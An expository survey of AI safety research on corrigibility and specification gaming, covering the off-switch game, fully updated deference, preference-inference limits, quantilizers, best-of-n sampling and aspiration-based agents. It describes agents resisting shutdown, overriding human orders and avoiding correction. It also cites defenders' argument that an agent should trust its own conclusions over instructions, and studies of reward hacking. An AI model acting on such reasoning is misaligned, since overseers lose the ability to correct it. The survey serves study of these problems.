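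Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues point out in *The Off-Switch Game* (2016) that an agent that can't learn more about its reward function can ignore its uncertainty and act exactly as if the average of all the possible reward functions were the true one. Uncertainty affects the agent's behaviour only when it can learn something before it acts.

### The off-switch game

In the off-switch game, a robot doesn't know how much an action is worth to a human. It can take the action, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the human decide whether to switch the robot off. Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. Taking it is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. An informed, rational human would allow the action only if it was good, so deferring to the human is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6 on average.

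Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues prove that a robot never does worse by deferring to a rational human than by acting or switching itself off, and does strictly better if it thinks the action could turn out either good or bad. The result requires the human's decision to depend on the action's value. If the switch were triggered at random, the value of deferring would be a weighted average of the values of acting and switching off, which can't exceed the higher of the two.

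They also consider a human who makes mistakes, mostly when little is at stake. This human allows an action worth U with probability 1/(1 + e^(−U/β)), where β now measures unreliability. If β is 5, the human would wrongly stop the good action 12% of the time but allow the bad one only 1.8% of the time, so deferring would still be worth 5.1.

For a robot whose beliefs about U follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the advantage of deferring over the next best option is

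σ² × s − |μ| × c.

Here s is the average rate at which the human's chance of allowing the action rises with U, and c is the chance that the human overrules what the robot would otherwise have done. The robot has the most reason to defer when it is very uncertain and the human's decisions track U closely.

A human who errs equally often whatever the stakes gives a confident robot much less reason to defer. With the same payoffs of +10 and −20:

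| Robot's probability that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of deferring to a perfect judge | Human error rate above which the robot won't defer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | −2 | 6 | 43% |
| 0.9 | 7 | 9 | 18% |
| 0.99 | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2.0% |
| 0.999 | 9.97 | 9.99 | 0.2% |

In the first row, a robot that won't defer switches itself off. In the others, it acts without asking.

If the robot's beliefs are correct, overriding an unreliable human is the right thing to do. For example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't let the toddler switch it off. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) shows that when people aren't perfectly rational, a robot that infers their preferences can always do better than one that follows their literal orders. It also finds that the robot performs worse when it has the wrong model of what people care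 about or how rational they are, and suggests that robots should err on the side of obedience.

Suppose the action has a 0.6 chance of being good, but the robot puts the chance at 0.999. The robot will then act without asking a human who errs 1% of the time. Acting is worth −2 on average, whereas asking would have been worth 5.9. An agent that searches through many actions is especially likely to make this mistake, because the actions it is surest about will tend to include those its prior overrates.

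Designers might respond by making the robot less confident than the evidence warrants. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues show that this strengthens its incentive to defer but makes it less useful, because it becomes worse at choosing which action to propose. The loss grows with the number of actions the robot can choose from.

### Misleading answers and reluctance to learn

Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, argues that the theorem needs assumptions too strong for real agents. In one example, an AI assistant called Rob is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking could be worth anything from −10 to 90 to her, all equally likely. Booking without asking is worth 40 on average, and deferring to Alice is worth 40.5 if she always answers correctly. But Alice might mishear the question, lie, or deceive herself about what she wants. If there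 is more than about a 1.2% chance that her answer is misleading, Rob expects to do better by booking without asking.

Rob would still be willing to hear Alice's answer, since extra information can't make its decision worse on average. But deferring also means accepting the answer. With a 2% chance that the answer is misleading, Rob would book the hotel whatever Alice said.

One reply is that Rob is right to ignore an answer that is probably mistaken. Neth agrees that this is reasonable if Rob has a reasonable prior. But designers turned to the off-switch game because they couldn't write a correct reward function, and writing a correct prior over reward functions is presumably just as hard.

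Neth's other objection is that some agents might not want information. The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that an agent never expects to do worse by getting free information if it maximises expected utility and is certain that it will update its beliefs by Bayes' rule. Agents that give extra weight to the worst outcomes may rationally avoid information, because it might mislead them. Exact Bayesian updating is also too hard to compute in general, so a realistic agent should have some doubt about whether it will update correctly. Any such doubt can make it rational to refuse free information in some situations.

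These objections defeat a guarantee that agents would always defer, but they don't show that agents would often refuse. Neth accepts that an agent might defer most of the time, but argues that one exception could be catastrophic if its effects were irreversible. Neth also sees no good reason to think exceptions would be extremely rare, given how often people misreport their preferences. *Human Control* (2023) gives a set of conditions under which an agent in an assistance game does shut down when it should. These conditions include the human never requesting an unnecessary shutdown and the agent knowing everything the human observes.

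### When the truth is missing from the prior

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) considers a robot that is uncertain what a human wants but does not allow for a programming error. One action is worth 2 − 52θ to the human and another is worth 1, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability. In 10% of cases, a programmer has made a sign error, and the robot thinks that the first action is worth 2 + 52θ. It then takes that action whatever the human tells it, because 2 + 52θ is greater than 1 for both values of θ. In half of those cases, or 5% of the total, θ is 1 and the human loses 50. Since no outcome is worth more than 2, the average value to the human across all cases is at most −0.6.

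Giving this robot a shutdown command doesn't help if the robot decides whether to obey it, because the faulty robot expects to gain by carrying on. Programming the robot to automatically obey the command raises the achievable average to 0.9, but the robot may then avoid situations where people can give the command.

Carey tries two ways of removing that incentive. The first is a large reward for shutting down, but the robot then shuts down even when it has no fault, so it produces nothing. The second is to compensate the robot for whatever it would have expected to gain by carrying on. This works if avoiding the command leaves the robot slightly worse off than allowing it, but fails if avoiding it brings even a tiny benefit. Carey concludes that the theorems about uncertain agents are "no substitute for a working shutdown button".

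The robot fails because its prior rules out the true reward function. If it had given some probability to a sign error, the human's orders could have revealed the mistake. Defenders can therefore recommend a broader prior, and *Inverse Reward Design* warns that its method needs a prior that includes a reasonable approximation to the true reward. Carey doubts that designers can cover everything that might matter, because exact reasoning about all possible worlds and values is intractable. Designers would have to use approximations and get those right too.

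Milli and colleagues suggest having the robot obey the human for a fixed number of steps, then test whether its model predicts the human's orders accurately. Carey objects that a robot tested for some kinds of error is just as unsafe when it has others. This seems right, but a test that catches common errors would still reduce the risk.

### Fully updated deference

In the off-switch game, the robot can learn what the human wants only by deferring, which Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues acknowledge is an important limitation. If it had another source of information, the robot might disable the switch, learn what it needs to know and then decide for itself.

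Suppose that the robot in the numerical example can study people until it knows whether the action is worth +10 or −20. Learning this and then deciding for itself is worth 6, the same as deferring to a perfect judge and more than the 5.3 it gets from deferring to someone who errs 5% of the time. An agent that is uncertain about its goal has a reason to learn from people, but learning from them may be better for it than letting them shut it down. Once it has learned all it can, it has no further reason to defer. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* makes this objection to using moral uncertainty to keep an AI system under human control.

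Some defenders reply that this demand is impossible to meet. They argue that a rational agent that has worked out what people value should eventually trust its own conclusions over their mistaken instructions, and that people would be better off as a result. They are right if the agent's method of learning leads it to people's real values.

Making an agent uncertain about human values fails if its designers have defined those values wrongly. Suppose they define human values as whatever human brains most strongly want. While the agent knows little about brains, it treats a shout of "stop" as useful evidence. Later it studies brains in detail and concludes that they most want heroin. It then learns nothing new from people's protests. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes a similar problem, in which an AI plans to fill the universe with paperclips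 in people's favourite colour. The AI is unsure which colour that is, but it is certain that it should make paperclips.

Fully updated deference is therefore dangerous only if the agent's prior or definition of value is mistaken. However, it makes those mistakes harder to catch, because the agent may defer throughout its early testing and stop deferring only when it knows more. Making its uncertainty permanent wouldn't help, because an agent that no evidence could persuade would learn nothing from an order to stop.

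### Preferences that behaviour cannot reveal

An agent may be unable to learn what people want even if it can observe them without limit. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) describe a person by a reward function and a planner, which turns the reward function into behaviour and includes all the person's biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the behaviour and has to infer both from it.

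Take a chess player who often loses. Several explanations predict exactly the same moves:

| How the player chooses moves | What the player wants |
|---|---|
| Tries to get what they want, but makes certain mistakes | To win |
| Does the same as someone with the opposite goal | To lose |
| Plays these moves whatever they want | Nothing |
| Always takes the most rewarding move | To play exactly these moves |

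For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function. Watching more of a player's games therefore can't establish whether the player is trying to win, and if the player claims to be, that claim is one more action to explain. Without some assumption about the planner, an agent can't rule out a reward function under which its own policy does at least half as badly as the worst possible case.

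When theories fit the data equally well, scientists often choose the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann show that this doesn't work here. They measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest program that can produce it. Any complete explanation must contain enough information to generate the player's moves. The last two explanations in the table add almost nothing to that information, so they are close to the simplest possible. The second is about as simple as the first, because a program can turn one into the other by reversing two signs.

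They also argue, without proving it, that a sensible explanation is more complex than the useless ones. It has to specify people's biases in detail, such as why an irrelevant number affects what they will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. People in different cultures, and even the same person at different times, disagree about what counts as a mistake.

*Strong implication of preference uncertainty* points out that when two theories always make the same predictions, no evidence can change their relative probability. This doesn't matter for predicting behaviour. But an agent helping a chess player needs to know whether to suggest good moves or bad ones, so its choice will always depend on its prior.

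Armstrong and Mindermann leave open the possibility of learning preferences. People routinely judge what others want and often agree, so they must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity. Designers could build such assumptions into an agent, for example by telling it to trust what people say about their goals under certain conditions. A model trained on human writing may already be able to reproduce many of these judgements. Designers would still have to decide which judgements count as evidence of people's values, and that decision would become part of the proxy. Some researchers would rather agents didn't learn people's actual goals at all.

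### Acting on the worst plausible case

A pessimistic agent scores each option under the least favourable hypothesis it still considers plausible, then chooses the option with the highest score. The Lavaland robots did this by sampling reward functions that fitted the designer's proxy and scoring each square by the lowest reward any of those functions gave it. An ensemble of reward models that uses the lowest score among its members works on the same principle.

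Pessimism can protect people when averaging over possible rewards would not. Suppose an unfamiliar square is worth −100 with probability 0.9 and +1,000 with probability 0.1, while a familiar one is worth 5. The unfamiliar square is worth 10 on average, so an agent that maximises expected reward will enter it. A pessimistic agent will choose the familiar square because the unfamiliar one could be worth −100. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues acknowledge that a robot that avoids unknown lava will also avoid an unknown pot of gold.

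The worst case also depends on the zero point of each reward function. Suppose two actions score 5 and 0 under one hypothesis, and −1 and 0 under another. A pessimistic agent chooses the second action, whose lowest score is 0. Subtracting 20 from both scores under the first hypothesis doesn't change which action scores higher under that hypothesis, but the actions' lowest scores become −15 and −20, so the agent now chooses the first.

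To make the hypotheses comparable, designers have to choose a common reference point. If every hypothesis gives the starting position a score of zero, the robot tends to stay where it is when it is very uncertain. If the reference point is instead the average behaviour from training, the robot falls back on familiar behaviour, and this worked best in Lavaland. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues expect the right choice to depend on the situation.

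Pessimism protects only against hypotheses that the agent considers. If reward functions that penalise lava have a combined probability of 1%, a random sample of 100 functions will miss all of them 37% of the time, and a sample of 500 will miss them 0.7% of the time. If the prior excludes them, no sample will contain one, and the agent may walk into lava.

Adding more hypotheses has the opposite risk. An agent that took every possible reward function seriously might do nothing, because nearly every useful action is terrible according to at least one of them. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues think asking the designer follow-up questions will be essential, because the answers can rule out hypotheses that would otherwise block harmless actions. But the agent again has to use its model of people to interpret each answer. Designers who tire of the questions may instead exempt actions that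 seem safe, and a strong optimiser could then exploit any mistake in the list of exemptions.

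## Quantilizers, which choose at random among the better actions

In 2015 Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed an agent called a quantilizer. It starts from a base distribution, which gives the probability that a trusted source, such as a human professional, would take each action. It ranks the actions by proxy utility, then picks at random from the top fraction q of the distribution. Unlike a pessimistic agent, it needs no list of dangers, because it never takes any action much more often than the trusted source would.

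### Picking from the top fraction

MIRI's *New paper*, which announced Taylor's proposal, gives the example of an agent told to make money on the stock market that doesn't care whether it causes a crash. Suppose that human traders act with the probabilities below. The proxy is expected profit, and the hidden cost is the average harm that profit leaves out, both in thousands of dollars:

| Action | Base probability | Profit (the proxy) | Hidden cost |
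|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulate prices, risking a crash | 0.1% | 500 | 1,000 |
| Trade on careful research | 9.9% | 40 | 0 |
| Buy an index fund | 60% | 10 | 0 |
| Trade on a hunch | 30% | −5 | 0 |

With q = 0.1, the quantilizer goes down the ranking until the base probabilities add up to 10%, which covers manipulation and research. It divides both probabilities by 0.1, so it manipulates prices 1% of the time and does research 99% of the time. With q = 0.5, the top half also includes 40 percentage points of the index fund's 60%, so the quantilizer buys the fund with probability 0.4/0.5, or 80%.

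| Agent | Average profit | Average hidden cost | Profit minus hidden cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human traders (q = 1) | 9.0 | 1 | 8.0 |
| q = 0.5 | 16.9 | 2 | 14.9 |
| q = 0.1 | 44.6 | 10 | 34.6 |
| q = 0.01 | 86.0 | 100 | −14.0 |
| Maximiser | 500.0 | 1,000 | −500.0 |

### Why the hidden cost grows by at most 1/q

Let D(a) be the base probability of action a, Q(a) the probability that the quantilizer takes it, and c(a) its hidden cost, which is never negative. The quantilizer divides some base probabilities by q and cuts the rest, so Q(a) is never more than D(a)/q. Therefore

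Σ Q(a) c(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ D(a) c(a).

The average hidden cost of a 0.1-quantilizer is at most 10 times that of the base distribution, and that of a 0.01-quantilizer is at most 100 times. The same limits apply to the probability of a disaster. If human signallers cause a train crash once in a million decisions, a quantilizer based on them with q = 0.01 will cause one at most once in 10,000 decisions, even if its proxy gives the crash the highest score, like the catastrophic proxy in Cross and colleagues' railway example.

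The bound does not depend on the proxy. A worse proxy or a more thorough search can ruin a maximiser, but neither can push a quantilizer's hidden cost above the bound. Limiting KL divergence from the base distribution doesn't offer this protection. A policy with a divergence of only 1.06 can spend 10% of its responses on a kind that has a one-in-a-million chance under the base distribution. A 0.01-quantilizer has a divergence of about 4.6, but it gives such responses at most 0.01% of the time.

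Lowering q loosens the bound on hidden harm much faster than it improves the proxy score. If proxy scores follow a bell curve, going from q = 0.1 to q = 0.001 raises the average score from 1.75 to 3.37 standard deviations above the mean, but multiplies the bound by 100.

### Optimality for a designer who knows only the average cost

Taylor also proved that no other rule gives a better guarantee if the designer knows only that the hidden cost is never negative and that its average under the base distribution is at most some number k. For all the designer knows, a single action carries the entire hidden cost, so a rule that makes an action t times as likely as the base distribution does could have an average cost of t × k. To guarantee an average cost of at most k/q, a rule must therefore give every action at most 1/q times its base probability. A quantilizer gets the highest proxy score within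 that limit by giving the top-ranked action as much probability as the limit allows, then the next, until the probabilities add up to one.

In the trading example, an agent that always did careful research would make research 10.1 times as likely as human traders do. Its average profit would be 40, and its hidden cost would be guaranteed not to exceed 10.1. The 0.1-quantilizer has a higher average profit, 44.6, and a slightly lower limit on hidden cost, 10. The agent that always did research would actually do more good, because research has no hidden cost. But a designer who knew that could forbid manipulation and wouldn't need a quantilizer.

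The guarantee requires random choice. If people might write any of a million equally likely trading plans, a rule that always selects the same plan makes that plan a million times as likely. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, points out that the same problem affects any agent that picks the single action with the best weighted sum of proxy reward and similarity to human behaviour. With a continuous range of actions, the possible loss has no limit.

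### When the proxy also omits benefits

The bound assumes that the proxy leaves out only harms. Suppose workers at a chemical plant spend 1% of their time repairing safety valves, and the proxy is the plant's output. Repairs rank low on output, so a 0.1-quantilizer based on the workers' actions never makes them. Large hidden benefits can also offset large hidden harms in a base distribution, giving it a low average hidden cost, but a quantilizer may drop the benefits and keep the harms.

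Carey extends Taylor's result to cover limited benefits. If no action has a hidden benefit above b, and the base distribution's average hidden loss is at most k, then a quantilizer's average hidden loss is at most

k/q + b(1 − q)/q.

With q = 0.1, this is 10k + 9b. If there is no limit on hidden benefits, the guarantee disappears. Carey works out which kind of agent then has the best one:

| What the proxy may leave out | Agent with the best guarantee |
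|---|---|
| Unlimited harms, limited benefits | Quantilizer |
| Limited harms, unlimited benefits | Imitator of the base distribution, or maximiser |
| Unlimited harms and benefits | Imitator |

In the second row, a maximiser is safe in the sense that it can't lose more than the largest possible harm. Whether it is better than the quantilizer depends on how that harm compares with its gain on the proxy.

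An agent acting freely in the world seems to belong in the last row, since ordinary actions can have enormous effects in either direction. Quantilizing suits narrower tasks, where doing somewhat better than people is enough and where people's behaviour avoids the harms that their stated goal leaves out. The proxy's scores also have to differ clearly among fairly common actions. If the scores are all about the same, the agent gains little over imitating people.

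### Three tests in simulated games

Carey tested quantilizers in three games, each with a proxy that a reinforcement learner could exploit. In the first, a car had to get out of a valley quickly, and the proxy rewarded it for being far to the right. In the second, a hopping robot had to stay up and move forward, and the proxy was how far it leaned forward. The third was video pinball, where the proxy was the game's score and the true reward was that score minus a penalty for trapping the ball between two bumpers. Carey collected recordings of people playing, ranked them by proxy reward, and trained each quantilizer to imitate the top fraction.

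In all three games, the maximisers got high proxy rewards but low true ones, and the quantilizers got higher true rewards. In the hopping game, the quantilizer with q = 0.01 did much better than plain imitation, but less selective ones barely improved on it. In the other two games, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation.

These results don't follow the theory closely. Only pinball met the condition for Taylor's guarantee, because its hidden reward was never positive, yet the clearest success came in the hopping task. Carey notes that the agents had only a sample from the base distribution and learned to imitate the top fraction imperfectly. A lack of data may partly explain the mismatch. There were 3,835 recordings for the hopping task but only 380 for pinball, so the top 1% of pinball games would be about four.

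### Finding a base distribution

A quantilizer makes the base distribution part of the value specification, and a mistake there can be as serious as a mistake in the proxy. In Cross and colleagues' example, a base distribution that sets railway switches at random would crash the trains a quarter of the time. With their catastrophic proxy, a quantilizer with q = 0.25 would then crash them every time.

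Demski and Garrabrant ask where trusted distributions would come from and how anyone would estimate their expected error. Estimating it from human records takes a lot of data. If people make 1,000 decisions without a disaster, we can be 95% confident only that their disaster rate is below about 0.3%. With q = 0.01, the guarantee would then allow the quantilizer a disaster rate of up to about 30%.

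Demski and Garrabrant also worry that designers can keep improving performance by lowering q until the agent suddenly fails. In the trading example, lowering q from 0.1 to 0.01 nearly doubles the profit. A designer who sees only profit would welcome the change, although it turns a net gain of 34.6 into a net loss of 14.

Machine learning could supply a model of human behaviour, but a very good model might predict a person's next action with near certainty. The top tenth of its distribution would then consist almost entirely of that action, and the quantilizer would just imitate the person. A worse model would spread its probability more widely, but some of that spread would come from uncertainty about what the person would do, so it might give a 1% chance to a reckless plan that no sensible person would choose. One possible remedy is to model the different plans people might have chosen if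 other ideas had occurred to them first.

Even with an ideal base distribution, a quantilizer is unlikely to find rare but excellent actions. If a researcher would write down a cure for a disease once in a trillion tries, a 0.01-quantilizer will do so at most once in ten billion. An even chance of finding the cure would require q to be at most two in a trillion, which would raise the bound on hidden cost to at least 500 billion times the human average. The limit on how much a quantilizer can raise an action's probability applies equally to discoveries and disasters, since brilliant and terrible plans can be equally rare in the base distribution.

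MIRI argues that this caution helps against strategies that people would find bizarre, such as lowering cancer rates by making another fatal disease more common. A quantilizer also rarely builds a maximiser to do its work if people rarely would, which answers a common objection to agents that settle for good enough results. But the protection depends on the base distribution, and *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) extends its results on power-seeking to quantilizers that draw uniformly from all available outcomes.

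### Repeated choices

Taylor showed that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games. The cap of 1/q applies to each choice, so ten successive choices at q = 0.1 can make a sequence of actions up to 10¹⁰ times as likely as it is under the base distribution. Suppose a fraud takes ten steps, and an honest employee would take each step one time in ten for innocent reasons. The employee would complete the fraud by accident once in ten billion tries. If each step makes up the top tenth of options by proxy utility, a quantilizer that chooses step by step will complete the fraud every time.

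The factors multiply only when the harm depends on the whole sequence of steps. If the harm from each step doesn't depend on earlier steps, the total hidden harm is still at most 10 times the employee's.

A quantilizer can avoid the problem by ranking complete plans and choosing only once, but it then gets much less out of each step. Suppose that each of ten steps adds an independent bell-curve amount, with a standard deviation of one, to the proxy score:

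| How the agent chooses | Average total score | Largest possible increase in hidden cost |
|---|---|---|
| From the top 10% at each step | 17.5 | 10 billion times |
| From the top 10% of complete plans | 5.5 | 10 times |
| From the top 79% at each step | 3.6 | 10 times |

A better compromise is possible if hidden costs depend only on which states the agent visits. The agent's total hidden cost is then at most the base policy's multiplied by the largest ratio between their visit counts. For example, if people leave a bank account empty 0.1% of the time and the agent leaves it empty 2% of the time, the ratio for that state is 20. An agent can maximise its reward minus a penalty proportional to the largest ratio. For a finite task with known rules, a computer can find the best such policy in polynomial time, so this kind of quantilizing is not fundamentally harder than ordinary planning. The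 policy still chooses partly at random, but it can no longer be described simply as picking from the top fraction. The guarantee fails for the fraud, where harm depends on a sequence of individually harmless steps, unless the designers define states that record the agent's history.

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) studies quantilizing agents that act over many steps and may observe the wrong reward. It leaves open how such an agent could adjust its threshold as it interacts with its environment. Carey describes the paper's analysis as limited to ergodic problems, in which, roughly, the agent can always recover from its mistakes.

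### Best-of-n sampling as a rough quantilizer

Language model developers already use something close to a quantilizer: best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses and returns the highest-scoring one. Like a quantilizer with q = 1/n, it can't return any response more than n times as often as the base policy writes it. But best-of-100 returns a response from outside the top 1% about 37% of the time, while a 0.01-quantilizer never does. To approximate the quantilizer, developers could draw 1,000 responses and pick one of the ten best at random.

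The cap doesn't ensure that the top-ranked responses are good. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, use a toy example in which x is the share of the base policy's responses that score below a given response, and the true reward is proportional to x¹²(1 − x). Quality therefore peaks at about the 92nd percentile of the proxy and falls to zero at the top. If the best response is worth 1, the average true reward is:

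| n | Best-of-n | Random pick from the top 1/n |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 8 | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| 13 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| 100 | 0.27 | 0.16 |
| 1,000 | 0.03 | 0.02 |

The random pick does better at n = 8 because the best responses are in the top eighth and it always draws from there. At n = 100 it does worse, because the whole top 1% is poor and best-of-100 sometimes misses it. The q in a quantilizer therefore has to be chosen well, like the n in best-of-n.

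Khalaf and colleagues state a theorem that, as n grows, the average true reward under best-of-n either keeps moving in one direction or turns exactly once. They call reward hacking inevitable on this basis, though the theorem also allows steady improvement. They claim that the theorem holds for every true reward, but it can't. Suppose that responses between the 50th and 90th percentiles of the proxy are worth 1, the top 0.1% are also worth 1, and all others are worth 0. The average true reward is then 0.40 at n = 1, 0.61 at n = 3, 0.07 at n = 30 and 0.63 at n = 1,000, so it turns twice. The conclusion does hold if the true reward itself rises and falls at most once as the proxy score increases. Otherwise, a developer who stopped at the first peak could miss a better one.

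### Softer selection

Khalaf and colleagues also study soft best-of-n, which draws n responses and returns response i with probability proportional to e^(λrᵢ), where rᵢ is its score. All n responses are equally likely to be returned when λ is zero, and the method approaches ordinary best-of-n as λ grows. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) treats both methods as approximations to the policy that maximises the average score minus a KL penalty. That policy has no useful cap on how much it can raise a response's probability. If scores run from 0 to 1 and the penalty's weight is 0.05, it can make a response up to about 485 million times as likely. Approximating the policy with n samples limits that factor to n.

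Another variant, best-of-Poisson, sets the n in best-of-n to one plus a draw from a Poisson distribution. When scores are uniformly distributed, its KL divergence is at most 0.007 higher than that of the KL-penalised policy with the same average score. Developers can adjust it by changing one number instead of retraining the model.

Khalaf and colleagues wrote an algorithm called HedgeTune to choose λ or n. It searches for the point where the true reward stops rising. They tested it first on 60,000 summaries of one Reddit post, after reversing the proxy's ranking of the best summaries. Even when they reversed only the top 5%, soft best-of-n with a tuned λ scored about 10% higher than ordinary best-of-n from roughly n = 50 onwards.

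A second experiment used proxies whose errors arose in training. Khalaf and colleagues followed Gao and colleagues' method, training small reward models on between 10,000 and 80,000 comparisons labelled by a larger one. In half the cases, they added random errors to a quarter of the labels. Each proxy then scored 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts. Where the true reward under best-of-n rose and then fell as n increased, soft best-of-n with a tuned λ reached the same peak and stayed close to it. Optimising for some proxies lowered the true reward from the start, and the best setting was then to ignore the proxy. In a few runs, the true reward fell or stayed flat before rising at large n.

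Soft best-of-n only matched the peak, so it offers little to a developer who already knows the best n, and is more useful when n is too large. But tuning λ also requires true rewards for a sample of responses. Khalaf and colleagues suggest getting these from a more expensive reward model or from a language model acting as judge, and either may make the same mistakes as the proxy.

### Pessimistic sampling

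Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove that best-of-n can get arbitrarily worse as n increases. Their bound, like Taylor's, relies on a limit to how much more likely any choice can become. Let ε² be the reward model's average squared error on the base policy's responses. Best-of-n makes no response more than n times as likely as it is under the base policy, so the average squared error of its choices is at most nε², and their average error is at most ε√n. If ε is 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, the average error could be up to 0.16 for n = 10 and up to 0.5 for n = 100. A small n limits this error but makes it less likely that any of the n responses is good.

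Their alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, gives a response with score r a weight of (r − τ)/β, or zero if r is below τ. The constant β sets how cautious the method is, and the algorithm chooses τ so that the weights average one. Suppose five equally likely responses score 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0, and β is 0.2. Then τ is 0.47, and the method returns the top three with probabilities of 13%, 33% and 53%. A 0.6-quantilizer would give each of them a third. Both rules cut off low scores and cap how much more likely any response can become, but InferenceTimePessimism still favours higher scores above the cut-off. It maximises the average score minus a penalty on χ² divergence, the measure that *Correlated Proxies* recommends.

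Huang and colleagues prove that, with the right β, the pessimistic method has the best possible guarantee for a given ε, up to a constant factor. For a fixed β, the guarantee also doesn't get worse as the number of samples increases. The worst-case loss of best-of-n shrinks only as ε^(2/3), even with the best n, while the pessimistic method's shrinks as ε. If ε falls by a factor of 1,000, the worst-case loss falls by a factor of 100 with best-of-n and 1,000 with the pessimistic method.

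They tested both methods on mathematics and chemistry questions. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, a small language model called Phi-3-Mini drew up to 8,192 responses per question. Compared with the model's accuracy without any selection, the percentage changes were:

| Reward model | Best-of-8,192 | Pessimistic sampling |
|---|---|---|
| OASST (1.4 billion parameters) | −5.6 | +0.9 |
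| Gemma-RM (2 billion) | +4.1 | +5.6 |
| Llama-RM (3 billion) | +12.1 | +12.0 |
| Armo-RM (7 billion) | +13.1 | +12.4 |

Pessimism clearly helped with the weakest reward model, but made little difference with the two strongest. Many differences across all the tests were not statistically significant. The comparison also favours the pessimistic method, because Huang and colleagues reported the best value of β they tried but kept n fixed for best-of-n. They suspect that the gap is small because answers to these questions are either right or wrong, and their theory predicts that best-of-n does nearly as well in that case. They expect a larger gap if graders also check the reasoning.

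The guarantee depends on the reward model being accurate on average for the base policy's responses, as *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) points out. It also depends on how one measures success. In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, Sriraman and Block (2026) measure how often one response beats another in a head-to-head comparison, which is closer to how developers train reward models. They prove that earlier alternatives to best-of-n are suboptimal by this measure. Best-of-n can still lead to reward hacking, but they give a variant that provably avoids it without losing statistical performance. Block worked on both papers, so the disagreement is over which measure matters. A win rate counts a disastrous response the same as one that is only slightly worse than its rival.

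Randomised selection has had less success with robots. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested it on models that turn camera images and written instructions into a robot's movements. Without selection, the robot completed its task safely 43.8% of the time and broke a safety rule 10.3% of the time. With 75 candidate actions, the better settings of soft best-of-n raised safe completion by about eight or nine percentage points, but a setting close to uniform choice lost most of that gain. No single setting gave both the most safe completions and the fewest violations for every type of scoring error tested.

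## Agents that aim for a target instead of a maximum

Quantilizers still rank options by a proxy, so a higher score always counts in an option's favour. But someone who sends a robot out for ten apples doesn't want as many apples as possible. Some researchers therefore propose giving AI systems goals they can fully meet, which they call aspirations, such as a number to reach or a range to stay within.

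### Satisficing

The economist Herbert Simon introduced the idea of satisficing in 1956. A satisficer looks through its options until it finds one that exceeds a threshold, then takes it.

A threshold sets the least an agent must achieve but doesn't limit what it may do beyond that. An agent told to harvest at least ten apples succeeds if it harvests ten, and also if it turns the whole countryside into orchards. *Aspiration-based Q-Learning*, a report on early experiments with target-seeking agents, cites Stuart Armstrong's warning that a satisficer able to modify itself could very easily meet its threshold by becoming a maximiser. A satisficer that tries to make success as likely as possible is already maximising a probability. It might disable anyone who could interfere with the harvest to raise its chance of success from 99% to 99.9%.

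The report instead proposes an agent that aims to harvest ten apples on average, neither more nor fewer, so turning the countryside into orchards would miss the target.

### How an aspiration-based agent chooses

SatisfIA, a project led by Jobst Heitzig at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, designs agents that aim for a target instead of a maximum. According to the project, these agents differ from quantilizers because they don't use a proxy utility function. Instead, they have an evaluation metric, a quantity that matters for the task but that people don't necessarily want more of, such as a patient's weight or the Earth's average temperature. They also have a world model that predicts how each action will change the metric.

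Hitting a target on average is easy if the agent doesn't care how. It can toss a suitably weighted coin, then either maximise or minimise the metric for the rest of the task. But an agent told to restore the pre-industrial climate might then choose at random between an ice age and a runaway greenhouse effect. Heitzig's team therefore designed an algorithm that can use more moderate actions. At each step, the agent does the following:

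1. It calculates the lowest and highest average totals it could still attain after each action.
2. It gives each action a target of its own, which is the attainable total closest to the current target.
3. It uses safety criteria to select two candidate actions, one with a target at or below the current one and the other with a target at or above it.
4. It chooses between the candidates at random, with probabilities that make their targets average out to the current one.
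5. After seeing the result, it sets a target for the rest of the task. This has the same relative position in the new attainable range as the chosen action's target had in the old one.

Suppose an agent has to raise a reservoir's level by an average of 8 cm over two days. On the first day it can leave the inlet closed, open it halfway to add 5 cm, or open it fully to add 10 cm. There is a 50% chance of overnight rain, which would add 2 cm. On the second day the agent can add either 4 cm or nothing.

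| First action | Attainable average total | Action's own target |
|---|---|---|
| Closed | 1 to 5 cm | 5 cm |
| Half open | 6 to 10 cm | 8 cm |
| Fully open | 11 to 15 cm | 11 cm |

If the safety criteria favour opening the inlet halfway, that action can serve as both candidates, because its own target is exactly 8. Since 8 is midway between 6 and 10, the target for the second day is midway between 0 and 4. The agent therefore tosses a coin to decide whether to add 4 cm or nothing. The level rises by 5, 7, 9 or 11 cm with equal probability, for an average of 8 cm.

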